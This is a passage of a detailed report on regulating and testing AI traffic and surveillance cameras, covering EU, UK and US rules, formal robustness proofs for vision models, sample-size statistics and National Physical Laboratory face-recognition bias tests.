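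Suppliers don't have to do any of this yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law to 2 August 2028. The ban on real-time face recognition by police has applied since February 2025.

A supplier that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system before the start date may go on selling the same type and model under the old conditions until the design changes significantly. The 2024 text also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would include most street cameras. These rules give suppliers a reason to sell the first unit of a new model before December 2027 and then put off improving it.

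### The draft European standards

Standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something a tester can check. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had completed only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a supplier runs its organisation, so a company could follow it fully and still sell a camera that performs poorly.

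The draft standard most relevant to street cameras is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18281. It defines ways to score computer vision on tasks such as detecting objects, tracking several at once and recognising events. It also specifies what testers must report to make a score reproducible, such as how they matched the system's boxes to the true ones. Its scope describes the results as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" which do not, on their own, guarantee stable performance in other settings, so a good score in June doesn't establish that the camera will work in December. Under the draft, the choice and weight of the measures depend partly on the consequences of errors. Suppliers who follow it should have comparable recall figures, but the buyer still has to decide whether, for example, 90% is enough.

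The draft also recommends test images that are statistically representative of real operating conditions. National standards bodies began their formal review, called the enquiry, on 19 March 2026. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists March 2027 as the planned publication date.

For robustness, prEN 18281 refers readers to another draft, prEN 18229-2, whose subject seems to have changed. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists it as a standard on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its summary describes transparency. DIN dates its edition of the draft January 2027. A contract that cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness may therefore cite a standard on another subject. Buyers would do better to write out the rain, glare and dirt tests they want.

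The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* has the supplier identify the system's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, then choose protective measures and run tests. Testing includes choosing the relevant attacks, stating what the attacker is assumed to know, and setting acceptance criteria. These requirements are useful because a camera may withstand an attacker who has never seen its model but fail against one who has a copy. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. It also lets a supplier replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if the supplier justifies this in the technical file, which could matter a lot for small roadside computers.

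Even if both drafts appear on time, suppliers will have less than a year to apply them before December 2027, and the presumption begins only once the Commission has cited them. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

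### Type approval and models that change

Type approval is an official decision that a model of device can be used for a legal purpose, such as proving an offence. In Britain, the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 makes a speed or traffic-light camera's record admissible only if the minister has approved that type of device and the police have met any conditions attached to the approval.

The manufacturer submits its design and sample devices. Testers expose the samples to heat, cold and electrical interference, then compare the samples' readings on the road with those of a reference instrument, using tolerances like the ones in the Home Office handbook. If the samples pass, the minister approves the type, and every unit built to that design can be used. Each camera still needs regular calibration, and the manufacturer has to go back to the Home Office before changing the approved design. A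 system can lose its approval, as one English camera system has.

This procedure suits a speed meter because speed is a physical quantity that a better instrument can measure. A meter that reads correctly at 30, 60 and 90 mph will almost certainly read correctly at 70. A learned model behaves less regularly between tested points. It may recognise 500 ordinary cars and still fail on a car with a bicycle rack across the back.

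Retraining makes the problem worse, because it can change every number inside the model without changing the camera's name or appearance. Approval of a learned system must therefore apply to one exact version of the model, and the manufacturer must repeat at least some of the tests after each update. Engineers can confirm the version with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does.

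The AI Act is more flexible. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as one. The plan for a street camera could include test images that the developers never train on, a minimum score for each kind of weather and road user, and a way to restore the previous version. Such a plan lets the supplier correct a fault quickly, but it is less convenient for a court than type approval, because the prosecution would have to show which version was running on the day of the offence and that it had passed.

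### The duty to check for bias: Bridges

British law has no type approval for face watchlists. The leading English judgment on police use of them is *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest outside an arms fair. He won on three of his five grounds: the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was defective, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

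The bias ground rests on the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The judges found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software didn't discriminate, though they did not find that it did. The court thought it understandable that the supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but held that the duty remained with the force. It also found that having an officer check each match was not a sufficient safeguard, because people also misidentify faces.

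The force had found no sign of bias in its alerts. But it had deleted the images of everyone who didn't match, as privacy required, so it could not calculate how often the software wrongly flagged people in each group. Suppose, for example, that cameras scan 10,000 white people and 1,000 black people, and wrongly flag ten white people and five black people. Most of the false alerts concern white people, yet a black passer-by is five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

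A force could meet the duty by testing the system, or having an independent laboratory test it, on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity are known, using the same threshold and cameras that the force uses on the street. The test would not require the supplier's training data. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus now lets suppliers and operators process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect the data and delete them afterwards. This permission does not require operators to look for bias, so the English ruling requires more of a police force on this point than the Omnibus does.

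### US federal rules

The main US federal rules on AI, in the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, cover only federal agencies' use of it. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A number-plate alert that leads federal officers to stop a car would seem to qualify. AI is also presumed to be high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or uses biometrics to identify people in public places.

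Before using such a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the expected real-world outcome and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor performance, train the operators, ensure that people can intervene and give those affected a way to appeal. As in *Bridges*, a vendor's refusal to share its code or data is not an excuse. The agency can still feed the system inputs and observe the outputs, or send the vendor test data and ask for the results.

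Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't comply, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The rules don't cover city police and state road departments, which run most American traffic cameras, though their own states or councils may adopt similar ones.

### What buyers put in contracts

Most laws don't set the figures a camera has to meet, so these usually come from the buyer. Buyers' specifications vary a good deal in what they cover. Transport for London's specification for pedestrian detectors, for example, sets no limit on missed detections.

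National Highways, which runs England's motorways, set clearer requirements for its radar detectors of stopped vehicles. They had to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, within 20 seconds, and no more than 15% of their alerts could be false. A system could meet these requirements and still miss one stopped vehicle in five, so National Highways needs other ways of finding them.

Under British police standards, number-plate cameras have had to capture 98% of plates and correctly read 95% of those, or about 93% of all plates. On a road with 10,000 vehicles a day, a camera that just met the standard would misread 490 plates daily. Most of these misreadings would match nothing on the police list, but the standard's two percentages don't show how many would match a listed plate, which is the number that matters to a driver.

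A threshold also means little without a sample size. Suppose a buyer requires 80% detection and stages 50 vehicle stops, of which the system detects 42. That is 84%, but with only 50 stops the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%, so the test has not shown that the system meets the requirement. The contract should therefore state how many events the test will include, in what conditions, and how sure the buyer wants to be that the system meets the threshold.

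Buyers can also demand terms that no authority will require. Before paying, a city can insist on a trial at its own junctions, access to the logs, notice of every model update and the right to refuse any update. It has much less bargaining power once the cameras are installed.

### Demands and the evidence that answers them

| Demand | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| AI Act: risk management | List of hazards; error limits set before testing, with reasons; results against those limits |
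| AI Act: data | Records of where, when and in what weather the images were taken; counts of rare cases; checks on the labels |
| AI Act: logging | Sample alerts traced back to the image, the model version and the reviewer |
| AI Act: human oversight | Trial in which reviewers face a known number of wrong alerts |
| AI Act: accuracy | Labelled test on images from the intended setting, with separate results for each condition and group |
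| AI Act: robustness | Tests in rain, glare, darkness and with a dirty lens; faults introduced on the device itself |
| AI Act: cybersecurity | Hostile tests against an attacker whose knowledge and access are stated |
| AI Act: conformity assessment | Technical file; for biometrics without official standards, an outside assessor's certificate |
| AI Act: monitoring after sale | Service records, including misses found by watching sampled video |
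| British type approval | Laboratory and road tests against a reference instrument; proof of the approved version; calibration records |
| *Bridges*: equality duty | False-alert rates by sex and ethnicity, at the threshold used on the street |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test before use, impact assessment, monitoring records and a working appeal route |
| Purchasing contract | Acceptance test on site, with the events, conditions, sample size and confidence level agreed beforehand |

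## Mathematical proof about a vision model

A mathematical proof can cover every very slight variation of a picture at once. A road test can show that a camera read 500 number plates correctly, but there are too many variations to test what it would have done if each picture had been very slightly different. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the count of possible pictures has more than 70,000 digits.

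The property that engineers usually try to prove is local robustness. Take a model f, an image x and a limit ε. The model is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x

A guarantee of this kind is a certified bound. It is attractive for vision models because it needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it doesn't show that f(x) is right. If the model misses a wheelchair user in x, the proof shows only that it misses her in every nearby image too.

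### Working out the bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the model with a range and calculates the range of the output. Suppose a toy model looks at two pixels, with brightness x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

s = h1 − h2 − 0.5

The model reports a person if s is above zero. For x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, h1 is 1.0, h2 is 0.2 and s is 0.3, so it reports a person.

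If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and h2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest s these ranges allow is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is above zero, so no change within the limit can alter the answer.

With a limit of 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the proof fails although the model is robust. The lowest h1 occurs when x1 is 0.5 and the highest h2 when x1 is 0.7, so the two can't occur together. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two units share their inputs, so its range for s is twice as wide as the true one. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. If every two layers doubled the width, 20 layers would make it about a thousand times too wide.

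Tighter methods keep track of formulas. When x1 is at least x2, s equals (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5, which simplifies to 2 × x2 − 0.5. Since x2 is at least 0.3, s is at least 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

At a limit of 0.14, x1 can fall below x2, so h2 is sometimes zero and no single formula covers every case. The tool can put a straight line above the bend in h2, but this gives a lower bound on s of −0.02, just too low to prove that s stays above zero. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into two cases: s is at least 0.02 when x1 is at least x2, and at least 0.22 when x1 is smaller and h2 is therefore zero. Both bounds are above zero, which completes the proof.

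| Largest change per pixel | Lowest s by intervals | Lowest s by straight lines | Lowest s after splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Robust |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Robust |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Robust |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.02 | Not robust: x2 = 0.24 changes the answer |

Splitting takes time because each unit that can be either on or off may double the number of cases. Twenty such units can produce about a million cases.

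Developers can also train a model so that its bounds stay tight, but this makes it less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six classifiers trained this way. One of them classified 83.5% of the small CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a tool could prove that 66.0% of its answers were both correct and robust to changes of two grey levels out of 255. For a model trained to withstand eight grey levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per picture, the tool ran out of time on about 5% of the 60,000 checks.

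### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the model, so it also works for large ones. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a formula in 2019 for how large the change may be:

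R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. p is a lower confidence bound on how often noisy copies get the top answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius R limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, R allows a change of 0.0015 per value, or about 0.4 of a grey level. A cloud that darkened every value by ten grey levels would produce a total change 26 times as large as R.

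The vote also takes a lot of computation. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the software needs about 690 noisy copies of the image that all get the same answer. The larger roadside computer in the Bengaluru design handles about 400 frames a second, so it would need 1.7 seconds for one image. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise R only to 0.95. Stronger noise also raises R, but σ = 0.25 is already 64 grey levels, and much stronger noise would hide a distant pedestrian. The guarantee applies only to the model with the vote. It is lost if a supplier certifies that model but installs the plain one to save time.

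### Patches of limited size

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot. If it covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each colour value by half the scale, the total change is 8.7, or 15 times the radius above. Patch certificates therefore limit the area changed instead, allowing any change inside one patch of a stated size, anywhere in the image, and none outside it.

One method has the model classify 224 partial views of the image, each showing only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, and takes the most common answer. A patch 32 pixels wide can overlap at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of these strips. Suppose the model answers "person" for 170 views and "nobody" for 54. Even if the patch changed 50 answers from "person" to "nobody", "person" would still lead by 120 to 104, so no patch of that width can hide the person. If the model had answered "person" for only 150 views, the same change would put "nobody"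 ahead by 124 to 100, so a patch could hide the person.

The model has to recognise a person from a narrow strip of the image, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The certificate does not cover a second patch, or a printed shirt that fills half the image because the wearer is standing close to the camera.

### Many boxes instead of one label

An object detector evaluates hundreds of possible boxes for each image, so somebody has to define what counts as unchanged output. A one-pixel shift in a box, for example, is usually harmless.

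The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a small detector from the YOLO family, which proposes 845 boxes per image. The property to prove is that at least one box still finds the same object with enough confidence. The proof rules out a miss, but the detector could still report a second car that isn't there. Such a proof is useful for a crossing, where a miss is the more dangerous error, but it gives little protection against wrong fines.

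If the position of the box matters, the proof has to bound intersection over union, the overlap measure used to score detectors. *VerifIoU* (2024) compares two ways to do this for a detector that draws a box around a runway. One calculates a range for each step of the formula, and the other finds the range of the whole formula at once.

Calculating bounds for the overlap formula one step at a time can fail a system that should pass. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 100 pixels across, the left edge of the system's box lies between 10 and 30, and its right edge lies between 110 and 130. Both boxes have the same top and bottom. The step-by-step method gives a shared width of at least 70 and a combined width of at most 150, so it guarantees an overlap of only 0.47, below the usual threshold of 0.5. But the boxes together never extend beyond 130, so the true minimum is 70/130, or 0.54, which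 passes. Treating the formula as a whole also worked better overall in *VerifIoU*'s experiments.

The method covers a single box. Most detectors remove duplicates by keeping the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so a slight change in confidence can change which box remains. *VerifIoU* leaves this step, and YOLO detectors, to future work. The proof also doesn't cover the tracker and decision rule that a roadside unit adds after detection.

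### What the tools can prove today

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each task consists of a model, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong verdict. The main track had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026, up from seven tools and 16 benchmarks in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

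The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up settled 3,108 without a wrong verdict. Developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The overall rate hides large differences. These are the winner's results on some of the vision benchmarks:

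| Benchmark | Parameters in the model | Image size in pixels | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small YOLO detector | Unclear | 52 × 52 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 0.1 million | Not given | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 32 × 32 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 32 × 56 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
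| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million | 224 × 224 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign tasks. The three networks in this benchmark store most or all of their parameters as plus or minus one so that they can run on small computers, and they recognise between 82% and 96% of German signs. The tasks use only nine images, each tested with five limits on how much the image may change, from 1 to 15, presumably in grey levels. A counterexample at a small limit also counts at every larger one for that image, so the tasks are far from independent. Because each image has only five tasks, the 36 tasks with counterexamples must cover at least eight of the nine images.

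The result for the small YOLO detector is much better, but its developers had trained it to resist attacks and had replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. Its input contains about 8,000 numbers, compared with about six million from a high-definition camera. The published table lists the detector as almost the same size as some unrelated database networks, probably by mistake. The other detector benchmark varies only two numbers per task, and the organisers have not yet published a description of it.

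The number of parameters doesn't by itself determine whether a proof succeeds. VGG-16 is by far the largest model here, and the winner proved every task for it, though some of those tasks change only a single pixel.

The tools themselves make mistakes. The winner gave one wrong verdict, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and another tool gave 94. Wrong proofs are hard to catch because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all the tasks with known counterexamples, so the results don't show whether ACT was better or wrong. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can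 check, and buyers who rely on such proofs should want the same.

### From errors in images to errors in behaviour

Local robustness concerns one image at a time, but an accident usually results from a series of decisions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

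They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, counted its errors and replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet recognised this in 67.5% of images, but reported that it pointed left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%. They joined this table to simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and a program calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees. They did not try to prove anything about the network itself.

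Part of this calculation can be done by hand. In the model, an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead turns right needlessly in about 27% of steps. After that turn, it wrongly turns right again in about 4% of cases. The chance of exceeding the 35-degree limit within two steps is therefore about 1%. This is partly because the model is coarse. It has only three headings within the limit, so a second turn to the same side always counts as exceeding it.

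Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time monitor, which rejects an image when activity inside the network matches patterns associated with large errors. The monitor accepted 82% of the images, and 76% of the headings for these were correct, compared with 70% without the monitor. If it rejects several images in a row, the system stops. The monitor lowered the calculated probability of an accident, and the system rarely had to stop. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within two hours.

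The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. It also assumes that the error at each step is independent of the last one. For a street camera, the independence assumption can be badly wrong, because a detector that misses someone in one image may go on missing them for the whole time they wait. Engineers can't use a table built from single images to distinguish such a detector from one whose misses occur at random, so they need to measure errors over whole waits before putting them into the model.

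### From a proof to a safe crossing

Li and colleagues found 423 assumptions behind the 321 guarantees in the papers they surveyed, and the papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. For a vision model, the three that matter most are which images the proof covers, which changes it allows and which version of the model it applies to.

A proof about a test image doesn't cover the next frame from the camera unless the two are almost identical. A passing car or a change in the light makes them differ by far more than two grey levels. Engineers can prove robustness around thousands of images and report the share that passes, but this share is a statistic that predicts performance on the street only if the images are typical of those the camera records there. As Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest, engineers could instead check each new image as it arrives, if the check is fast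 enough. This would flag answers that a small change to the image could alter, but not wrong answers that are stable.

The allowed changes are also usually very different from what happens outdoors. Rain may change some pixels completely and leave others unchanged. The benchmark with a moving camera is closer to real conditions because it covers physical movements. But its published examples use movements of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, while a camera on a pole can sway by centimetres in the wind. Larger movements widen the pixel ranges and loosen the bounds again.

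Finally, a proof applies to one set of parameters and one way of calculating with them. Retraining invalidates the proof, and storing the parameters with fewer bits to fit a small computer can too. Many tools model the calculation with exact numbers, while computers round at every step, so an answer close to the boundary may differ between the proof and the device. The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because the old tolerance for rounding could have allowed both a proof and a counterexample to count as correct for the same task.

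Proof works much better when a program has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. One long-standing benchmark in the competition uses networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state what the advice must be over whole ranges of situations. Some of these requirements took days to check when researchers first tried, but the winning tool now checks most of them in under three seconds.

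The controller at a pedestrian crossing is even simpler. Engineers can prove that it never cancels a request while the detector reports somebody waiting, and that it keeps every request after the detector signals a fault. They have to measure how often the detector misses somebody.

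## Tests on labelled images and what they can show

Testers measure how often a detector misses somebody by running it on labelled images and counting its errors. A badly chosen set of images, careless labels or too few independent cases can each make a poor detector look good.

### How to build the test

Testers draw the images from the operating domain. A random sample of a year's video would show mostly daylight and dry weather, so they often collect extra images of rare conditions and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night, and a tenth of pedestrians cross at night. If half the pedestrians in the test images were filmed at night, the raw miss rate is 4.5%, but the rate on the street is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. A buyer also needs to see the night rate, because the overall rate doesn't show how much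 worse the camera does after dark.

Two people should label each image without seeing the system's output or each other's labels, and a third should settle disagreements. Labellers who start from boxes drawn by the system tend to accept them and miss the people the system missed.

Developers must not train or tune the model on the test images. Splitting the frames of one video at random breaks this rule in effect, because almost every test frame would have a near-identical neighbour in the training set. Testers should instead use footage from sites and days that don't appear in the training set. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who adjust a model after each result gradually fit it to the test images.

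To score a detector, testers usually go through its boxes from most to least confident. They pair each one with the labelled box it overlaps most, if the overlap is large enough and that labelled box is not already paired. Any unpaired box, detected or labelled, counts as an error. Testers should fix the confidence threshold beforehand, at the value the camera will use in service. Otherwise they can pick a value that suits the test images.

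### Three more scores

Recall and precision describe a detector at one threshold. Average precision summarises all thresholds. Testers lower the threshold step by step, and at each step n they note the recall Rₙ and the precision Pₙ:

AP = the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Suppose a video shows four offending cars. Detector A's detections, from most to least confident, are wrong, right, right, right, right. Detector B's are right, right, wrong, right, and it never finds the fourth car. Their average precision is almost the same, 0.68 for A and 0.69 for B. But an authority that issues fines could set B's confidence threshold high enough to catch two offenders with no false alerts. No threshold does that for A, because its most confident detection is wrong. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors during development, but a buyer needs the results at the threshold the camera will use.

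For trackers, one common measure is IDF1. It pairs each real vehicle with one of the tracker's identity numbers and counts frames:

IDF1 = C / (C + M/2 + W/2)

IDF1 is 2C / (2C + M + W), where C is the number of frames in which a vehicle has its paired number, M is the number in which it doesn't, and W is the number of detections with a wrong identity. If a tracker detects a car in all 100 frames but gives it a new number after 60, then C is 60, M and W are both 40, and IDF1 is 0.6. This measure matters for a speed camera that times cars between two lines, because a car whose number changes between the lines has no valid speed. IDF1 gives more weight to vehicles that stay in view longer, so a car parked for ten minutes counts 300 times as much as one that passes in two seconds.

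Calibration error measures how closely a system's confidence scores match its accuracy. Testers group the outputs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a plate reader has an average confidence of 95% across 1,000 readings and gets 850 right, the gap is ten percentage points. The result depends on the number of groups, which CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for computer vision requires testers to state. Opposite errors can cancel out. A plate reader that always reports 90% confidence, but is right on 98% of plates by day and 82% at night, has no calibration error if the test has equal numbers of each.

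### How many cases are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and for small p it is very nearly

p = 3/n

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without an error. If they plan to allow one error, they need about 47,000. They have to choose the number of cases in advance, because extending a test whenever an error turns up gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error.

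The cases must also be independent, and neighbouring video frames are not. Thirty thousand frames at 30 frames a second make up less than 17 minutes of video. If that video shows 100 vehicles for 300 frames each, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of frames per vehicle and r is the correlation between errors in frames of the same vehicle. With r at 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 200 cases, and the upper limit on the error rate is 1.5% instead of 0.01%.

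A low rate of false alerts per frame can still produce many false alerts a day. A camera running at 30 frames a second records about 2.6 million frames a day, so at one false alert per million frames it would raise about 2.6 false alerts daily. At that rate, Bengaluru's 5,000 cameras would raise about 13,000 a day.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

The share of alerts that are right depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing looked for occurs. With recall r, base rate b and a share f of the other vehicles triggering an alert,

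precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 1 passing vehicle in 20,000 is wanted, the system detects 95% of wanted vehicles, and 0.012% of the others trigger an alert. Of every million vehicles, 50 are wanted and the system detects 47 or 48 of them. It also raises about 120 false alerts, so about 70% of its alerts are wrong. Detecting every wanted vehicle would barely change that percentage. For half the alerts to be correct, the supplier would have to cut the false-alert rate to about 0.005%.

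On a road where 1 vehicle in 1,000 is wanted, the same camera would be wrong in only 11% of its alerts, a precision of 89%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of wanted and other vehicles, its precision would be 99.99%. Buyers should therefore ask for recall and the false-alert rate, and use them with the base rate on their own roads to calculate precision.

### Volunteers in the crowd

Ground truth is hard to get on a busy street, because nobody knows who all the passers-by are. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, solved this by sending about 400 volunteers through the crowd at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk past the cameras, so they knew who had passed and when. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes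 the test, which used NEC's NeoFace, the software both police forces were using.

The testers later replayed the video against about 178,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, black and white people. In one run they added the volunteers' own photographs to the list, so any pass without a correct alert was a miss. In another they left those photographs out, so any alert for a volunteer was false. Each run covered about 4,000 passes.

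At a threshold of 0.64, the software recognised the volunteers on 79% of passes and raised no false alerts. At 0.56, it recognised them on 94% but raised a false alert on 1.15%. At the default of 0.60, the corresponding figures were 89% and 0.30%. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so Mansfield estimates that a list of 10,000 would produce one for every 6,000 people. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest day of the test, so a list of that length would have produced about six false alerts that day.

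The 89% may be slightly too high. In an earlier run at the same threshold, the system recognised only 85%. The testers then loosened the settings that decide which faces are good enough to compare, and ran the same video again. Testing on new video would show how much of the improvement carries over.

At a threshold of 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one false match, and 22 of them were black, although black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60, only seven people had one: four Asian, three black and none white. Mansfield treats the system as equitable at 0.60 because the imbalance was not statistically significant. But the lack of a significant difference among seven people is weak evidence that there is none. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 1.5%. This comparison proves little alone, because it was chosen after seeing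 the result, but it agrees with the pattern at lower thresholds.

### The same volunteers, other software

The National Physical Laboratory kept the video and photographs and has since tested other products on them. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers another system for live video. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's software, which British police use to search their national database for a face from a still image. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) covers the product chosen for a new national service. The products' thresholds use different scales, so they can't be compared.

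| Software and images | Threshold | Correct matches | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight, live video | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% |
| Corsight, live video | 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Corsight, live video | 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | 0.30% | 3.27% | 6.98% |
| Cognitec, photographs | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cognitec, photographs | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
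| Cognitec, photographs | 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| Idemia, photographs | 3500 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Idemia, photographs | 2010 | 100% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |

All the false-match rates are for a watchlist of about 180,000 images. Corsight's seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people, too few to compare groups. At threshold 50, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and black women had the highest rate, 2.67%. That rate would be about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and about 1 in 3,750 with one of 1,800. Only the shorter list would meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments, so a police force can make the same software meet or miss the limit by changing the length of its watchlist.

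Even the rates by ethnicity can hide large differences between men and women. At Cognitec's threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for black women but 0.4% for black men. These searches create a risk for people already in the database, because the software may wrongly put one of them forward as a suspect.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports that the police setting returns over 99% of true matches. It doesn't give the threshold, but the laboratory got that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The real database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test list, so false matches should be more common at any threshold. The Home Office points out that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every match, but the laboratory didn't test how well they do this.

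Idemia's perfect score depends on a gap between its highest-scoring false match, at 3051, and its lowest-scoring true match, at 3981. Any threshold between them gives no errors on these photographs, but the testers found the gap using the same photographs. If the 3,914 searches without a true match were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false-match rate would be 3/3,914, or about 1 in 1,300. However, the searches came from only 401 people, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will probably do so in the next. Counting people instead of searches gives an upper limit of about 1 person in 130 with a false match. For black women, of whom there were 60, the limit is 1 in 20.

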